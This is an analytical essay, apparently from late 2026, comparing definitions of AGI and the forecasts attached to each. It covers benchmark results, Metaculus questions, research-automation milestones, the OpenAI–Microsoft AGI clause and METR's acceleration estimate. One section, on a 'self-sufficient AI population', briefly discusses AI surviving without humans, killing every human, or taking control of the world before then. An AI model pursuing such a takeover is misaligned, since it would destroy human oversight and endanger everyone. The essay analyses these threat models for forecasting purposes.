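When p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57 percent. At p = 0.5, weak scores count for more, and GPT-5 gets 49 percent. As p approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean of the ten scores, which is zero if any score is zero. The same trade-off came up with fusion, where an efficient laser can make up for low target gain but nothing can make up for a lack of tritium.

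*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition strictly, requiring parity across the full profile, so the systems tested in 2025 fail whatever their average score. Astra is a year newer than GPT-5 and would surely score higher. Todd expected even GPT-5.4 to improve, especially on memory, when working through a harness, the software that feeds a model information and manages what it retains, but he doubted that it would reach full marks on every ability.

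### Learning an unfamiliar game

The researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, not what it already knows. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the ARC-AGI test, came out in March 2026. It is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and people can solve every one. According to Forrester, leading AI models were scoring about 1 percent before Astra.

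ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9 percent in a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In the second harness, Astra also needed fewer actions on 96 percent of levels than the median human among those who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

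Efficiency depends on the measure used, though. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817. The foundation paid human players a basic fee of about $13 per game attempted, so the same sum would have covered nearly 1,500 human attempts.

This is the best evidence that any existing system meets a definition of AGI built around learning. But ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and it thinks a future AGI should manage the games in the standard harness too. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people learn. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the test covers only a very specific part of general intelligence. It is also hard to confirm by testing that a system meets a definition that includes "any skill", because each success leaves other skills untested.

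### The case that AGI is here

The fullest argument that AGI had arrived appeared in *Nature* seven months before Astra. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) concluded that large language models were already AGI by reasonable standards.

Chen and colleagues object to definitions that require a machine to do almost everything humans can do. Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, sums up the objection by asking which human the machine must match. If the standard is the best human performance on every task, no individual would pass, yet people readily credit one another with general intelligence. Chen and colleagues therefore look for breadth across several domains and strength within each.

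Erika Johnson, writing for the researchers' university, describes their three tiers of evidence for AGI. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. The researchers judged that models had passed the first two. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time.

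Chen and colleagues don't require an AGI to have a body, and point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not reduce his intelligence. They also don't require it to set its own goals, and compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked a question.

The philosophers who responded on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* were mostly unpersuaded. Tim Maudlin pointed out that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any written test without intelligence, so behaviour alone doesn't prove intelligence. Forecasters mainly want to know what a system can do, and behaviour is enough for that, even though Maudlin may be right about intelligence. Daniel Story's complaint is more relevant to them. He objected that the essay they were discussing starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later treats some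 of those tasks as human peculiarities that don't count. A forecaster who followed the whole argument would be dating two different thresholds.

Asking which human a machine must match is a good objection to any definition of AGI that combines the best abilities of everybody. It is a weaker defense of systems with poor memory, because nearly every adult can start a job and get better at it over several months by learning from mistakes.

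### The case that it is not

The psychologist Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro wrote a reply to Chen and colleagues, and Marcus gives a longer version of it in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that general intelligence has always meant coping with unfamiliar situations, and that high test scores are poor evidence of it because developers train systems on similar material. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs of people, including photographs they have never seen, without any wider ability to reason. In one comparison, language models often rated news sources much as people did, but stayed confident when people became unsure.

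Later results have weakened some of these arguments. The reply played down AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics as mostly a rapid search through known techniques, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has since helped to solve long-standing problems. The games Astra played on ARC-AGI-3 were also unfamiliar, as the critics had asked. In a post that the forum user gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus accepted that Astra appeared to be "a genuine advance". He answered Huang more harshly, and Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

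In early 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made a simpler case by listing things that people could do and the best models could not. Several items on the list need revising.

Todd wrote that AI often failed at simple web navigation. Brockman now says Astra fills out forms and moves between web pages "often at superhuman speed", and OpenAI reports leading results in browser use, so AI has largely overcome this weakness. Todd also rated AI below human experts at original research, but in parts of mathematics it no longer is.

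Existing systems have had partial success with projects that last more than a couple of days. Forrester's description of "competent" AGI includes carrying out related tasks over several days, and the firm judges that Astra meets it, again under close supervision. Todd's example of such a project was organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Much of that work is waiting, reminding people and changing the plan when they let you down, and a good score on a computer game is little evidence that a system can do it.

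Both writers mentioned running a vending machine at a profit, which Todd said was especially hard for AI when customers tried to cheat it. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether AI has become better at dealing with such customers, because its games follow fixed rules and nobody in them lies. Todd's point that models misjudge how confident to be is also hard to check, because there are few good tests of metacognition.

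Learning on the job is the gap that has clearly lasted. Cotra listed it as a gap along with flexible long-term memory, and argued that neither could be closed just by finding the right prompt or harness. Forrester holds that AGI has arrived, but says that Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends. Memory matters even within a single game. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, a change in how Astra kept its earlier work raised its best score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. This could mean that better harnesses will close part of the gap without a new kind of model, which would count against Cotra's view.

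### Toner's fuzzy cloud

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks people should stop arguing about whether AGI is here and retire the term. It was useful when researchers adopted it in the early 2000s. AI systems then each did one thing, such as reading postcodes or filtering spam, and "AGI" pointed toward something far more capable. Toner calls the concept a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, they lay in the same direction, so it hardly mattered which one a speaker meant. Existing systems now meet some definitions of AGI but not others.

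AI has improved unevenly, so it meets different definitions of AGI at different times. If it had progressed evenly from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate, it would have met them all at about the same time. According to Toner, AI was already general in a meaningful sense when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* makes a similar case by comparing language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though every later one is better. OpenAI's charter definition remains unmet, so the dates already span more than four years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

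Fusion researchers also had competing definitions of "ignition" until a National Academies review chose one in 1997, which made NIF's success easy to date. AGI has no equivalent body to choose a definition, and the companies that might agree on one have a financial stake in the choice.

Todd agrees that more precise terms would be better, but thinks the human-level threshold still matters. An AI that can do only part of what people do is a tool that makes its users more productive. One that can do almost everything would be more like a large addition to the workforce, and could change the economy far more than electricity or the internet did.

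A little arithmetic supports Todd. Suppose AI takes over a share a of the work in some job, and does it so quickly that only the rest takes up a person's time. Each worker's output then rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − a)

When 90 percent of the work is automated, a worker produces ten times as much, and at 99 percent, a hundred times as much. But the number of workers still limits total output until the last one percent is automated.

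But each job has its own line. AI could cross the one for software engineering years before the ones for nursing or running a company, and Todd expects that AI might automate AI research before most other work. A single date for "human-level AI" would then come after many of the changes that made people want the date. The reply to Toner shows that parity with people matters, and it gives a good reason to specify the job each time.

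### AI that needs no people

Cotra proposes a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a replacement for AGI. AI systems would meet this threshold if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

To do so, they would need to control everything that keeps them running. Robots would have to maintain the power stations and data centres. To grow, the AI population would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new places to put them. Over longer periods it would need to find new materials and energy sources, which means doing original science. Cotra thinks such a population will more likely than not exist within ten years, and says that many people who believe AGI is already here would find that view crazy. Cotra considers this a merit of the definition, because people can miss this disagreement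 when they only use the word "AGI".

The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. AI might be able to run a power station while people still choose to run it themselves. Cotra expects companies to automate quickly once they can, so the delay between ability and deployment should be short. She also expects a period when people still do a few jobs and nobody is sure whether the machines could keep running without them.

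Self-sufficiency is a clearer threshold than most, but it comes late. Cotra chose it because AI would have to be self-sufficient before it could kill every human without destroying itself. She accepts that AI might take control of the world sooner, while still relying on people for physical work. A government that waited for self-sufficiency could therefore act too late, and most of the economic changes that Todd describes would probably have happened by then.

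### Moved goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard, and there are good examples to support both accusations. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) quotes Chen and colleagues' complaint about "hypotheses that retreat before each new success". Marcus and his co-authors say that others have weakened the term AGI, often under commercial pressure.

ARC Prize raised its standard after Astra's success. Within six months of launching ARC-AGI-3, the foundation was considering how its next tests might measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself). Most of the 500 people who set the baseline for ARC-AGI-3's games would probably do badly on a test of innovation. The foundation can defend the higher standard because it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it has kept the same definition. A critic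 who had treated the games as the definition could not make that defence.

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a test of AGI to Huang, asking whether AI could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion within five to twenty years. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. He then made an already narrow test easier by adding that the company would not have to keep its value. In the same interview he said the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia were zero. Duprey reports that by August he was telling investors that such milestones were "kind of senseless". Eleven days later he declared that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counts this as his second declaration of the year.

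Forrester's charge against Marcus is weaker. Forrester says that Marcus helped develop the well-educated-adult definition, then switched to ten requirements from a bet, several of which sound more like superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). That would clearly be moving the goalposts if Astra had met the first definition, but Forrester doesn't show that it had.

Criteria set in advance help only if they state what counts as a pass. In August 2025 Forrester defined AGI by three capabilities: learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. A year later it declared that AGI had arrived, although it found Astra "just barely over the thresholds" for two of them and weak at collaboration.

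### The definitions in December 2026

| Definition | Threshold | Status | Main missing ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General as opposed to narrow AI (Toner's earliest sense) | One system handles many kinds of task | Met by 2022 | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth, with expert-level strength in several domains | Met, on their assessment | None |
| ARC Prize, after Chollet | Learns any skill a human can, as efficiently | Human efficiency passed on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness; unproven elsewhere | Learning in open-ended situations |
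| "Levels of AGI": competent | Median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Rated one level lower in 2025; no clear evidence of a pass since | Learning from long experience |
| Burnell and colleagues | Median adult in all ten faculties, on Kahn's reading | Awaiting adequate tests | Probably learning |
| Legg's minimal AGI | The cognitive things people can typically do | Unmet | Learning on the job |
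| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult's level in ten abilities | Unmet by GPT-5, at 57 percent; newer models should score higher | Storing long-term memories |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Unmet | Working without close supervision |
| OpenAI's looser wording | "Generally smarter than humans" | Impossible to settle | Depends on the reader |
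| OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft | Technology able to generate $100 billion in profits | Far from met in March 2026 | Profit, which is not an ability |
| Cotra's self-sufficient AI population | Survives and grows with no humans alive | Unmet | Running its own physical supply chain |

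## How forecasting questions date a weak and a full AGI

Forecasters can't settle a bet on AGI until someone defines it with tests that anyone could check. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has two questions that define it this way, an easier one about "weakly general AI" and a harder one about "general AI". By late 2026, about 1,800 people had answered the easier question and about 1,900 the harder one. For each question, the site combines their forecasts into a median date, which the forecasters collectively consider as likely to be too early as too late.

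### The criteria

Anthony (2020) posed the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. Metaculus (2020) posed the harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, that August. For each question, a single system has to meet all four criteria in that question's column of the table.

| Area | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
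| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90 percent on Winograd sentences | 90 percent on average in a 57-subject exam, and at least 75 percent in each subject |
| Mathematics and programming | Beat three-quarters of students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
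| Games and robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model Ferrari from the instructions |

A typical college-educated person should find everything in the first column easy. Everything in the second is meant to be possible for at least some people.

In a Winograd sentence, the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." This is Bar-Hillel's problem with the box in the pen. Language models scored above 90 percent on such sentences before ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics; the threshold was 600 in 2016. But the criteria also require that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Training data taken from much of the web probably contains more, and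 outsiders can't check.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four criteria for weakly general AI because it is the only one with an opponent. In the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019, judges tried to tell programs from people. The closest result to a pass came in the March 2025 study, where GPT-4.5 fooled the judges 73 percent of the time. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at once. The researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, and without that instruction it fooled the judges only 36 percent of the time. The result satisfies a common description of the Turing test, but a contest judge with more time and practice might be much better at spotting the program.

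Early machine-learning programs failed at Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game, because the player has to make many correct moves before scoring any points. Uber's Go-Explore program beat the first level in 2018, but it needed more than a billion frames of play, compared with about 22 million in a hundred hours at 60 frames a second. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a newer model might need far less practice, though the ARC games are turn-based and Montezuma's Revenge runs in real time.

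The weak question was still open in the second half of 2026, largely because nobody had shown one system passing all four tests under the stated conditions. AI companies have little reason to try, since few customers want a model that plays an old Atari game. A trader on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, gave this game and the single-system rule as reasons to bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* instead depended on whether industry experts agreed. Another user refused to bet on those terms, saying experts are biased.

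The general question is further from settled. Leading models average more than 90 percent on the exam, though even a perfect system could lose marks because some of the official answers are wrong. They also solve much harder programming problems than those in the interview set. The Turing test is 24 times as long as the one GPT-4.5 passed, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the criteria, adds that the judges are instructed to challenge the system. The requirement that a robot build the car also remains unmet.

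The robot requirement makes this threshold stricter than most definitions of AGI, which cover only cognitive tasks, but a system could still pass without being general. The very few traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance of that at 76 percent, with the market's creator as the judge.

### How the dates have moved

In a snapshot taken between late July and late October 2026, forecasters' median date for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, with the middle 50% of the probability falling between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. For general AI, the median was 8 November 2030, with the middle 50% between March 2028 and October 2036.

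Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had a median of 15 April 2030 in early December. Earlier Metaculus snapshots of the two questions, including those from January 2025, July 2025 and June 2026, show how the medians moved.

| Snapshot | Weakly general AI | Months away | General AI | Months away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January and February 2025 | December 2026 | 23 | April 2030 | 62 |
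| July 2025 | May 2027 | 22 | – | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 | June 2033 | 92 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 | February 2033 | 80 |
| July–October 2026 | September 2027 | 10–13 | November 2030 | 48–51 |
| December 2026 | – | – | April 2030 | 40 |

From January 2025 to June 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI stayed about two years away. Manifold's market opened with an even earlier median of 18 October 2025, and the question was still unresolved when that day passed.

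AI exceeded forecasters' expectations on most measurable tasks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. In August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters had been even more cautious.

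AI can improve faster than expected on the tests that AI companies care about while the weak AGI question, which has four fixed criteria, stays open. Progress on FrontierMath, for example, doesn't help meet the Montezuma's Revenge criterion. A forecaster who considered only general progress would have predicted too early a date for weak AGI and too late a date for the mathematics results.

### From weak AGI to superintelligence

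A third Metaculus question covers the time between weak AGI and superintelligence. Its median was 28.1 months in the same snapshot, with a range from 8.45 to 117 months. Adding 28.1 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Forecasters would then seem to expect superintelligence before general AI.

But the medians can't simply be added. The gap can't be shorter than zero, and a quarter of the probability is on almost ten years or more, so the gap can exceed its median by much more than it can fall below it. A rough calculation that fits a long-tailed curve to each range and treats the two as independent puts the median for superintelligence around 2032. Only 357 people answered this question, so their views may differ from those of the larger groups.

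### Why uneven capability spreads the dates

Suppose a full definition of AGI requires n abilities, and each one arrives at a random time during the next R years, independently of the others. The n arrival dates divide the period into n + 1 gaps. On average the gaps are the same length, so

expected date of the first ability = R / (n + 1)

expected date of the last ability = nR / (n + 1)

With ten abilities over ten years, the first arrives after 0.9 years on average and the last after 9.1. Someone who counts the first ability as AGI and someone who requires all ten would expect dates more than eight years apart, even if they agreed about every ability. Someone who requires any eight of the ten would expect to wait 7.3 years.

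A longer list of abilities delays the expected date of the last one, but only up to a limit. With four abilities, the first is expected at two years and the last at eight. With 50, the first is expected at 0.2 years and the last at 9.8.

The assumption of independence matters more. If one advance delivers all ten abilities, the definitions are met on the same date. If a common advance starts the process and the abilities then arrive at random times over two years, the first and last are only 1.6 years apart on average. The abilities in Metaculus' general question seem to be only partly linked. Larger language models improved at both exams and programming, but assembling a model car also depends on robot hands and on training data from the physical world. Robotics alone could therefore determine the date.

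### Averaging over definitions

A forecaster who doesn't know which definition somebody has in mind can work out a chance of arrival under each one and average them. If w is the probability that the person means weakly general AI, the chance that "AGI" has arrived by date t is

P(t) = w × F(weak, t) + (1 − w) × F(general, t)

where each F is the chance of arrival by t under that definition. The next table applies this to the snapshot from July to October 2026. It assumes that probability accumulates evenly between the quartiles Metaculus gives.

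| Weight on weakly general AI | Weight on general AI | Median date for "AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | September 2027 |
| 80% | 20% | March 2028 |
| 50% | 50% | February 2029 |
| 20% | 80% | Early 2030 |
| 0% | 100% | November 2030 |

By early February 2029, for instance, the chance is about 67 percent for weakly general AI and 33 percent for general AI, an average of 50 percent.

Changing the weights on the definitions from 80–20 to 20–80 moves the median by about two years, even if nobody's beliefs about AI change. A newspaper might report that shift as a forecaster losing confidence in the technology. The effect is larger if existing systems already meet some of the definitions, and someone who gives those definitions more than half the weight has a median date in the past.

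The averaged date helps predict how people will use the word "AGI". For planning, it's better to keep the dates separate, because a chatbot that passes a Turing test doesn't help a company that needs a robot.

### Milestones in AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a sequence of milestones rather than one all-purpose date. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone comes when the company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human team in the world working without AI. The third milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all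 white-collar work.

These thresholds measure usefulness directly, but no company will hold the contest, so someone has to judge what a company would choose. Choosing a measurable stand-in is also hard. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their model had used the length of coding task that AI can complete. They did not know what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. In August they added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers.

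The forecasts changed little that month. Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who expected the earliest dates, gave a 50 percent chance of SAR before 2029. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. All of them now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

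The group reached the new SAR dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

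The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several depend on recent data from one company. The February date also uses only the matching runs, which are the model's most extreme cases. Even the fastest version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 below 4 percent. If the model was wrong about the speed-up, it may also be wrong about what follows. Lifland and colleagues examined possible explanations for the miss without reaching firm conclusions. I think the METR estimate is a good reason to expect earlier dates, but I put little trust in the exact month.

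In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50 percent, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also warns that people discussing "timelines" may mean quite different events, such as the arrival of a new capability, its effects on the physical world, or the moment when people can no longer change the outcome.

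Kokotajlo's forecasts show how easily such dates get mixed up. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median for AGI as 2027 in January 2025, 2028 a month later and the end of 2029 by that August. In April 2026 his median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Because an Automated Coder is a narrower achievement than AGI, this change doesn't show that he returned to his earlier AGI forecast.

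The milestones also depend on one another. Mowshowitz expects TED-AI soon after an SAR, because an SAR could do the research that leads to it. The arrivals in the earlier calculation would then be close together instead of scattered over the whole period. Building robots and factories might still take longer.

According to Digg, Shane Legg said on 25 November 2026 that "minimal AGI" had an over 50 percent chance of arriving before 2028, and he provisionally put the chance at 65 percent. The next table compares forecasts for that deadline. The figure for weakly general AI again rests on the assumption that probability accumulates evenly between quartiles.

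| Milestone | Forecaster | Chance before 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, July–October 2026 | About 54% |
| General AI | Metaculus, July–October 2026 | Under 25% |
| Minimal AGI | Legg, November 2026 | 65% |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Over 50% |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Mowshowitz, November 2026 | A little under 50% |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% |

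AI that dominates top experts (TED-AI) is a much greater achievement than winning at Montezuma's Revenge, yet forecasters give it similar chances. This is partly because the forecasters disagree, and the Metaculus figures also predate METR's report. But the general question would not resolve on the day a TED-AI appeared, because somebody would still have to connect it to a robot and give it the model kit to assemble.

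These forecasts are not independent either. Metaculus' page for the general question now lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the factors users are weighing. If the two sets of dates move together, one group may simply be persuading the other.

### All tasks and all jobs

Small changes in a question's wording can also lead the same group of people to give different dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50 percent date was 2116.

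That gap of 69 years is hard to justify, because a machine that could do every task of a surgeon or a teacher could do the whole job. Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, since the researchers asked participants to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would do. Participants may have considered adoption anyway, or the word "occupation" may have made them think of trust and responsibility, which are easy to overlook in a list of tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so few would have noticed the conflict.

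Both dates had moved since the previous year's survey, from 2060 to 2047 for tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for occupations. A 13-year change in one year is large, but the 69-year gap due to wording is about five times as large. Choosing which of the two dates to quote therefore affects a forecast more than either revision does.

The researchers' forecast for one narrower achievement already looks far too late. Todd reports that more than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though nobody had formally validated the result when Todd wrote in October. If the result is correct, the median was about 28 years too late. An error of that size would suggest that both dates for AGI are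 too late as well, though it wouldn't show which is closer to the truth.

### The AGI clause

For several years, the arrival of AGI also had a contractual meaning. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and gained rights to its technology that would lapse if AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how this clause changed. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI promised Microsoft some of its "pre-AGI technologies", but its only public definition of AGI was the one in its charter, which no court could easily apply. The 2023 agreement replaced that definition with the $100 billion profit test.

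In October 2025 the companies changed who would decide. OpenAI could declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would then end on

min(date the panel verifies AGI, end of 2030)

AGI in 2028 would have ended Microsoft's access to those methods two or more years early, while AGI in 2035 would have made no difference. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's models had no fixed end date and lasted until AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, which is a good reason to have someone else decide. A panel still needs a definition to decide whether a threshold has been reached, and in February 2026 the companies said their definition had not changed.

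Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. It kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI became free to sell through other cloud providers. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge read the terms the same way.

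*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) describes another revision in July, but the loss of exclusivity it reports was already in the April terms. By the time Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era in September, the revenue share between Microsoft and OpenAI no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived.

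## Whether partial AI delays or hastens the full goal

The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in November because AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. None of the weak forms in the five earlier cases could work on its own successor. A heart pump, for example, can't design an artificial heart. AI may resemble the earlier cases in other respects. It could absorb demand for the full goal, supply money and knowledge for it, or owe its success to developers who avoided the hardest problems.

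### Whether existing AI is good enough for most buyers

Partial AI may delay the full goal by meeting much of the demand for it. A company that wants software written or customers' questions answered can already get much of that from coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision, and from chat assistants. It would therefore gain less from a system that could also learn a job over several months or repair a boiler. If those abilities are expensive to develop, an AI company might earn more by improving its coding agent a little each quarter. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, cheap shale gas had a similar effect on energy researchers.

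Sales of existing AI have grown quickly. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Todd calculates that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026.

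But strong sales would also be the first sign of absorbed demand, so it matters more whether the same customers would pay for the missing abilities. A patient who is doing well on an assist pump has no use for a total artificial heart, but a company with a good coding agent would still want one that learned from its mistakes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that the lack of basic learning abilities makes models less productive at work (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). If he is right, AI companies are missing out on sales to their existing customers. They also have plenty of room to expand, since by Todd's figures only 5.7 percent of work tasks were AI-assisted at the end of 2025.

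The companies' spending supports the same conclusion. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Some of the computers will serve existing products to more customers, but committing this much would be an enormous risk for a company that expected to sell only those products.

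Companies' stated aims are weaker evidence, because ambitious aims help attract investors. OpenAI's charter is about AGI, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who used to run the research group Epoch AI, told Patel in an earlier interview that they were starting a company to automate all work. None of these companies appears to regard coding agents as its final goal. Absorbed demand, which significantly set back work on the artificial heart, looks like the least important of the three effects for AI.

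### How METR measured Anthropic's research

The knowledge AI contributes is harder to measure because most of the research is secret. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

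The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent rate divided by earlier rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95 percent interval) |
| The same index, with other analysis choices | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
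| Models from all developers | 1.4 | – |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

Unreleased models also affect the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that internal models rule out the view that Anthropic made one sudden advance with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed at the old rate, though someone who saw only the public models could argue for it. He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

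Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

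Readers can see the index scores behind the estimate that progress has doubled. But Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted the reasons behind METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR calls that guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

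Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

### Google's different answer

A month before METR's assessment, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and that Google's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate.

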